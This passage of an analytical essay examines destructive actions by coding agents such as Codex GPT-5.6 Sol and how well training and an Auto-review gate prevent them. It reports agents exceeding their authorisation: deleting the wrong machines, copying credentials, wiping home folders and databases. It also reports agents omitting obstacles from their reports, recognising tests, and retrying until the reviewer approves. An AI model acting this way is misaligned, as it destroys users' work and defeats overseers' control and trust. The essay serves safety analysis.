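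| Hidden instructions to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Hidden instructions of all kinds, including to delete or alter data | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Hard monitoring benchmark, counting a rollout as caught if any action is denied | 96.1% | 3.9% |

Including deletion and tampering raises the miss rate for hidden instructions from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The rate of serious misses may therefore be lower than 9.8%.

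After a denial, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If each overeager proposal independently has a 9.7% chance of approval, an agent that makes three in a row will get at least one approved about 26% of the time. But any approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that also makes harmless requests could try ten times, which raises the chance to about 64%. These figures are rough because the reviewer's errors are unlikely to be independent.

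OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and a model that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Such a model could also do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. The user's unsaved edits are normally in the project folder, so Auto-review will not check whether the agent overwrites them. Training and prompting have to prevent that kind of damage, while the gate adds a second check on actions outside the folder.

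### GPT-5.6 without the cautious prompt

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July in three sizes named, from largest to smallest, Sol, Terra and Luna. It had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions not to overwrite users' work. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the new models to protect that work without the extra instructions, while also making them more autonomous. Its test for this behavior places a user's changes where the agent could easily destroy them during a difficult task.

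| Model | Left the user's work intact | Left it intact and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of test tasks, Sol damaged protected work more often than GPT-5.5, in 17% of tasks compared with 12%. When the user's work survived, Sol was correct slightly more often, in about 53% of tasks (0.44/0.83) compared with 50%. The test is deliberately difficult, so damage should be much rarer in ordinary use.

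The published scores don't establish that training replaced the prompt with a five-point drop in score, because Sol and GPT-5.5 differ in much more than their instructions. GPT-5.5 may also have had training against overwriting, since OpenAI introduced that training with GPT-5.3-Codex. A clean test would compare four versions of one model, with the training, the prompt, both, or neither. The published scores cover only one version of each model, and without the number of test tasks it is hard to tell how much of the difference is chance.

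### Overreach in simulated internal use

The overwriting test covers one kind of damage. To look for others, OpenAI simulated how Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company by having both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue unfinished sessions from real internal use. Another model simulated the results of their tool calls, using a copy of the code and records of earlier calls. To check realism, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time; random guessing would give 50%.

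A monitor then rated the last turn of each session for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase in its real internal use. The overall rate remained low, and none of Sol's actions reached level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

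In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them in the place it searched, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code, which may have destroyed some unsaved work. In another, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job could not read its cloud files, Sol, without authorisation, searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine.

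A penalty based only on the amount of change could not distinguish the right target from the wrong one, either among the virtual machines or between the two "Q3 Plan" emails.

OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. It also found that Sol tended to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. On a separate test of whether the model asks for confirmation while operating a computer, Sol scored 0.93 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.94. Overreach in coding therefore increased while the confirmation score barely changed, which fits the earlier evidence that caution learned in one setting may not carry over to another. But the simulation counts several kinds of misbehaviour together, so it does not show how much of the increase was destructive.

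### The file deletions of July 2026

Within days of the release, users reported serious losses. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. Joey Kudish said that Sol completed his task and then began a cleanup he had not requested. A helper agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home folder. He later recovered the files from backups. Bruno Lemos reported that Sol ran destructive tests on a live database and emptied its tables. Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac while using Full Access.

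OpenAI investigated a handful of reports of deletions, and Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex. The deletions most commonly occurred in Full Access, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, a variable that normally contains the path to the user's home folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

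Many programs store settings in the home folder, so as a sensible precaution an agent might point HOME to an empty folder, run a test and delete the folder afterwards. But if the change applies only to the test command, HOME still refers to the user's real folder when the deletion runs. The AI Incident Database describes a similar error in Shumer's case, where a helper agent reportedly resolved the variable to the wrong folder. Shumer stopped the process after it had deleted a lot.

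These incidents are evidence about the trained model without the gate, but they do not show how much safer the gate would have made it, because OpenAI has not published how often customers used each mode. If nine out of ten deletions happened in Full Access, the deletion rate there would be 81 times the rate elsewhere if 10% of sessions used that mode, but the same as elsewhere if 90% did. OpenAI has said only that Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens its own staff used in the Codex desktop app. People may also choose Full Access for riskier work, so even complete usage figures would not fully isolate the gate's effect.

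### Why trained caution can miss a mistaken path

A penalty for deleting important files affects a choice only if the model recognises that the files may be important. Suppose that removing a leftover temporary folder is worth 0.05 and losing the home folder has a side effect of 1. If the model treats the probability of having the wrong folder as q, the expected score for deleting it is

0.05 − λq

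Leaving the folder alone scores 0. With λ at 1 and q at 0.001, deleting it scores 0.049, so the model deletes it. The penalty would prevent this only if λ were above 50. Raising λ that far would make the agent useless, because in the disk-space task it stops clearing even the cache once λ exceeds 7.

Training on measured damage could still help. A rollout that destroys the home folder loses reward regardless of what the model expected, so the model might learn to use a new variable for temporary folders or to check the path first. But the mistake has to happen during training. If it occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts will contain it. The training copy also needs a home folder with files that the grader protects, because deleting an empty folder would look harmless. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a different error, reverting edits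 that another person had just made.

### What a gate would have had to compute

The text of the command is not enough for a gate to judge it. An instruction to delete everything in HOME is harmless if the variable points to a temporary folder and disastrous if it does not. A gate would have to:

1. find the value of HOME in the shell that will run the command
2. follow any links to identify the actual folder
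3. check whether the agent created that folder during the task
4. ask the user if it did not, or if the answer is unclear

The gate should then delete the exact folder it checked, in case the variable changes before the original command runs. None of these steps requires predicting distant consequences.

The sandbox alone would often have stopped the command, since the home folder is normally outside the project folder. Codex would then have had to request approval, and Auto-review could have examined the request. Slashdot quotes Sottiaux as saying that Auto-review checks for such actions. That is plausible, but Auto-review might not have caught every case, because it rarely looks up missing facts and missed 9.7% of overeager actions in testing.

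Lemos's database would have been harder to protect. A command to run tests may contain nothing about deletion, so a gate would have to check what the tests do and which database they use.

*The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in April an agent in the coding program Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. The agent made a single nine-second call to the company's hosting provider, Railway, which also deleted every backup stored with the database. Railway later restored the data from internal backups that it had not advertised, but PocketOS spent about 30 hours in crisis. A gate that allowed the deletion because backups existed, without checking that they would survive the call, would have made a serious mistake.

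Errors with variables also occur with other companies' models. Tom's Hardware attributes the 700-gigabyte deletion described earlier to a variable collision in a session with Claude. Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the session to another model, Opus 4.8, and the switch may have contributed to the error. If so, the case shows a weakness of relying on training, because trained caution belongs to a particular model and may disappear when the software substitutes another, whereas a gate outside the model would have stayed in place.

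### The August fix and later models

In August, OpenAI reportedly changed Codex's instructions, checks and training together. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists instructions not to reuse system variables such as HOME, stronger automatic checks on dangerous deletion commands, and further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies the target before any deletion and that OpenAI closed a route by which users could accidentally turn on Full Access.

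Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes deletion rates before and after the fix. Even if the deletions stopped, it would be hard to tell which of the combined changes was responsible. The target check addresses the July error most directly, since it can catch a wrong path even when the model is confident it is right. The other changes should reduce the number of mistakes that reach the check.

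Later models look better on at least one related test. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based partly on a real incident, of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, a model that never knowingly exceeds its scope could still do so by mistaking one folder for another.

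OpenAI has also begun to test how its models respond to the gate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) both include an evaluation called "Respecting Auto-Review". This test matters because a persistent agent may treat a denial as an obstacle to work around.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. If the omitted obstacle is an action the gate blocked, the user may not learn that part of the task is unfinished. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good scores a less reliable guide to how it behaves in real use.

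Complaints about destructive actions continued after GPT-5.6. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* (lasertiger), a GPT-6 Sol user reports that Codex damaged a server's core software when asked to restart the server, at a cost of more than $10,000. This single unverified report doesn't show how common such failures are.
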